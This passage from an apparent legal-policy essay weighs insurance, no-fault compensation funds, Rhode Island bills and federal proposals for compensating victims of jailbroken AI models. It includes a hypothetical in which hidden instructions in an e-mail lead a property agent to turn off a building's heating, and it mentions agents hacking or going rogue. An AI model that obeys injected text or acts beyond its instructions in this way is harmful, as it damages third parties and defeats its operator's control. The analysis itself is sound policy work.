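| Basic | 5 | 20 | 2 | 27 |
| Better | 15 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 28.75 |

The developer would save money by stopping at "basic", because the other developers would cover part of any disaster and it would not get the full benefit of preventing one. "Better" would be cheaper only if the developer's own cover and contribution came to at least about $670 million. An insurer could also refuse to cover developers without the better safeguards, or a regulator could require those safeguards. Nuclear operators face that kind of control through licensing and government inspections of their plants.

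A pool the size of the nuclear one would cover the billion-dollar jailbreak many times over, but less than a tenth of Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe. The Act also excludes claims that arise from an act of war, and an AI scheme that copied this exclusion would lead to disputes over jailbreaks by hackers working for a foreign state. No American nuclear accident has led to claims anywhere near the cap, so nobody knows whether Congress would keep its promise.

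Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it, and many have been moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that let general business policies exclude injuries arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. Other insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re has for years insured against AI systems performing worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These products are much better suited to a business whose chatbot makes an expensive mistake than to a developer whose model might help to black out a city. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks,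 although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the losses from the billion-dollar jailbreak.

Insurers can price cover for frequent frauds once they have a few years of claims data, but they have no such record for catastrophes. If a law required cover that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban the release of the models concerned. A legislature might therefore have to insure the losses above what private insurers will cover, as the government did in the early years of nuclear power.

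### A fund that pays without a finding of fault

A compensation fund replaces lawsuits against the developer. Developers pay a levy, and an injured person need only show that a jailbroken model contributed to the loss. The American vaccine programme works roughly this way. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose AI guarantee schemes, modelled on schemes in financial regulation and funded at least partly by the industry, for claims that ordinary litigation cannot handle.

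Ramakrishnan sees a case for public compensation, especially if AI leads to widespread unemployment, but he doubts that a government scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. Someone who loses their savings to ordinary fraud needs the money just as much as someone whose fraudster used a jailbroken model. A levy on developers partly answers this objection, because the industry that profits from the models would pay for harm connected with them. But the scheme would still have to determine which losses involved AI. Every fraud victim would have a reason to claim that a model was involved, and checking those claims would be expensive unless the fund covered only physical harm or large losses.

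A fund can also undermine the incentive to be careful. If the four developers with 115 frauds a year between them share the $115 million equally, each pays $28.75 million. The careless one could prevent $15 million of harm by spending another $10 million on safeguards, but its own levy would fall by only $3.75 million, so it would lose money by doing so.

The legislature could fix this by letting the fund reclaim money from careless developers. The fund has an advantage over individual victims because, having paid all 40 of the careless developer's victims, it does not need to know which 15 of them better safeguards would have protected. It can bill the developer $15 million, more than the $10 million the developer saved. Once that developer moves up to "better", total harm falls to $100 million a year, and each of the four developers pays $25 million.

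Premise (5) is therefore wrong about compensation. A fund of this kind would compensate the victims of the expert jailbreak and, if it were large enough, would compensate the victims of the billion-dollar one better than strict liability would. It would also preserve the inquiry into fault that Choi values. Strict liability still deters better, because a developer that pays for its own residual harm has a reason to take precautions that no court or official knows about. Lawmakers could recover most of that advantage by basing each developer's levy on its own record of harm. But a developer that pays more for every successful jailbreak is close to being strictly liable, and it has much the same reason to refuse to answer a nurse's question about doses.

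Premise (5) is more plausible when a judge chooses the rule. Courts can infer fault from a malfunction or reverse the burden of proof, but they cannot tax developers or order insurers to sell a policy. None of the milder rules that a court could adopt by itself would reliably compensate the victim of the expert jailbreak, so strict liability is that victim's only realistic way to get compensation in court.

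### Rhode Island judges the model's conduct

Rhode Island legislators have proposed a rule that is hard to place on this scale. In 2025 Senator Victoria Gu introduced Senate Bill 358, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House version, House Bill 5224. The House text, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), would make the developer of a very large model liable "regardless of the degree of care" it had exercised if two conditions were met. First, the model's conduct would have to amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. Second, it would have to be conduct that neither the user nor any business that had modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated.

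The condition about the user excludes all three jailbreaks in the table, because each criminal intended what the model did. The exclusion was deliberate. Gu said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*. Victims of deliberate jailbreaks would keep any negligence claim they had.

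The bill would still cover jailbreaks by someone other than the user. Suppose a property manager has an agent that answers tenants' e-mails and controls the heating. A stranger sends an e-mail with hidden text that jailbreaks the agent, which turns off the heating in January. The pipes burst and flood the shop downstairs. The manager did not intend this and may have had no reason to expect it. A human caretaker who did the same on a stranger's instructions would be negligent. The developer would therefore have to pay the shopkeeper even if its safeguards were the best available, unless it persuaded the court that the stranger was also a "user". The facts are similar to those of the blocked basin in *Rickards*, but the result is the opposite.

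The developer has a defence if the model met the standard of care that applies to people doing the same job. The standard is that of a human caretaker, not of other developers, so the developer can't escape liability by showing that nobody knows how to build a more robust model. The developer can therefore be liable without being at fault, but only if there was something like fault in the model's conduct.

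On 18 March 2025, a committee recommended holding the Senate bill for further study, the last action that BillTrack50 records. Carson and others introduced a successor, House Bill 8052, in February 2026. Under the new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), the test is whether the user intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. This test is better for the shopkeeper. Once hidden instructions in e-mails became well known, any property manager could reasonably anticipate them, so the 2025 version would stop protecting the shopkeeper. The 2026 version would still protect her as long as the manager had been careful.

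The 2026 bill has other problems. It drops the size threshold and counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so a university laboratory could be liable. It also makes the human standard of care an "absolute defense", even against ordinary negligence claims. For example, a user might pose as a nurse, get a model to explain dangerous doses, and poison a relative. If the same story would have fooled a careful pharmacist, the developer might escape liability altogether, even though it had left out a cheap identity check. The defence also refers to a "covered model", a term the bill no longer defines. According to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), a committee recommended on 26 March 2026 that this bill also be held for further study.

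The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would hold a business that deploys an AI system liable as if it were the developer when the business intentionally misuses the system contrary to the express warranty. This would help someone harmed by a solvent company that had jailbroken its own chatbot, but not someone robbed by an anonymous thief.

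A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would be more useful to jailbreak victims. It treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Jailbreaks are foreseeable, and a prompt does not alter the model. But the victim would still have to prove a defect, which the institute's separate strict liability bill for catastrophes does not require.

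### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This position is hard to reconcile with the framework under which developers would not be liable for misuse by third parties. It also leaves open how careful a developer has to be. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle that question or how to divide liability between the developer and the business that deployed the model.

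The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting alone. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that there might be no one liable for them. Deliberate jailbreaks are different because the criminal is liable, but the victim can seldom collect damages.

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy put forward a bill to close the first gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as imposing civil and criminal liability for hacking on both the developers and the operators of agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is a negligence standard. Roll Call's account of Hawley's bill refers instead to reckless design.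 On either reading, the developer in the forum jailbreak might have to pay if the thief had used the model to hack, while the careful developers in the other two cases would not. The bill could still have some effect on careful developers, because limiting a model's hacking skills is a decision about what to build and not only about how to guard it. Weil fears that courts will refuse to consider such decisions under ordinary negligence law, but a court applying the bill could hardly do so.

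An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, also proposes a standard close to negligence. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would override certain state AI laws but let states offer greater protection than it does, so a state could perhaps still adopt strict liability.

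Representative Lori Trahan's discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the proposal that would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. She released it on 7 October, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

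The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft released for comment, so Trahan would have to introduce it as a bill before Congress could vote on it. The Hawley–Murphy bill, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If Trahan's proposal returns in the next Congress, it will matter to jailbreak victims whether it includes a condition about the user's intentions. A clause like Rhode Island's would keep strict liability for agents that go wrong by themselves but remove it for the expert and billion-dollar jailbreaks.
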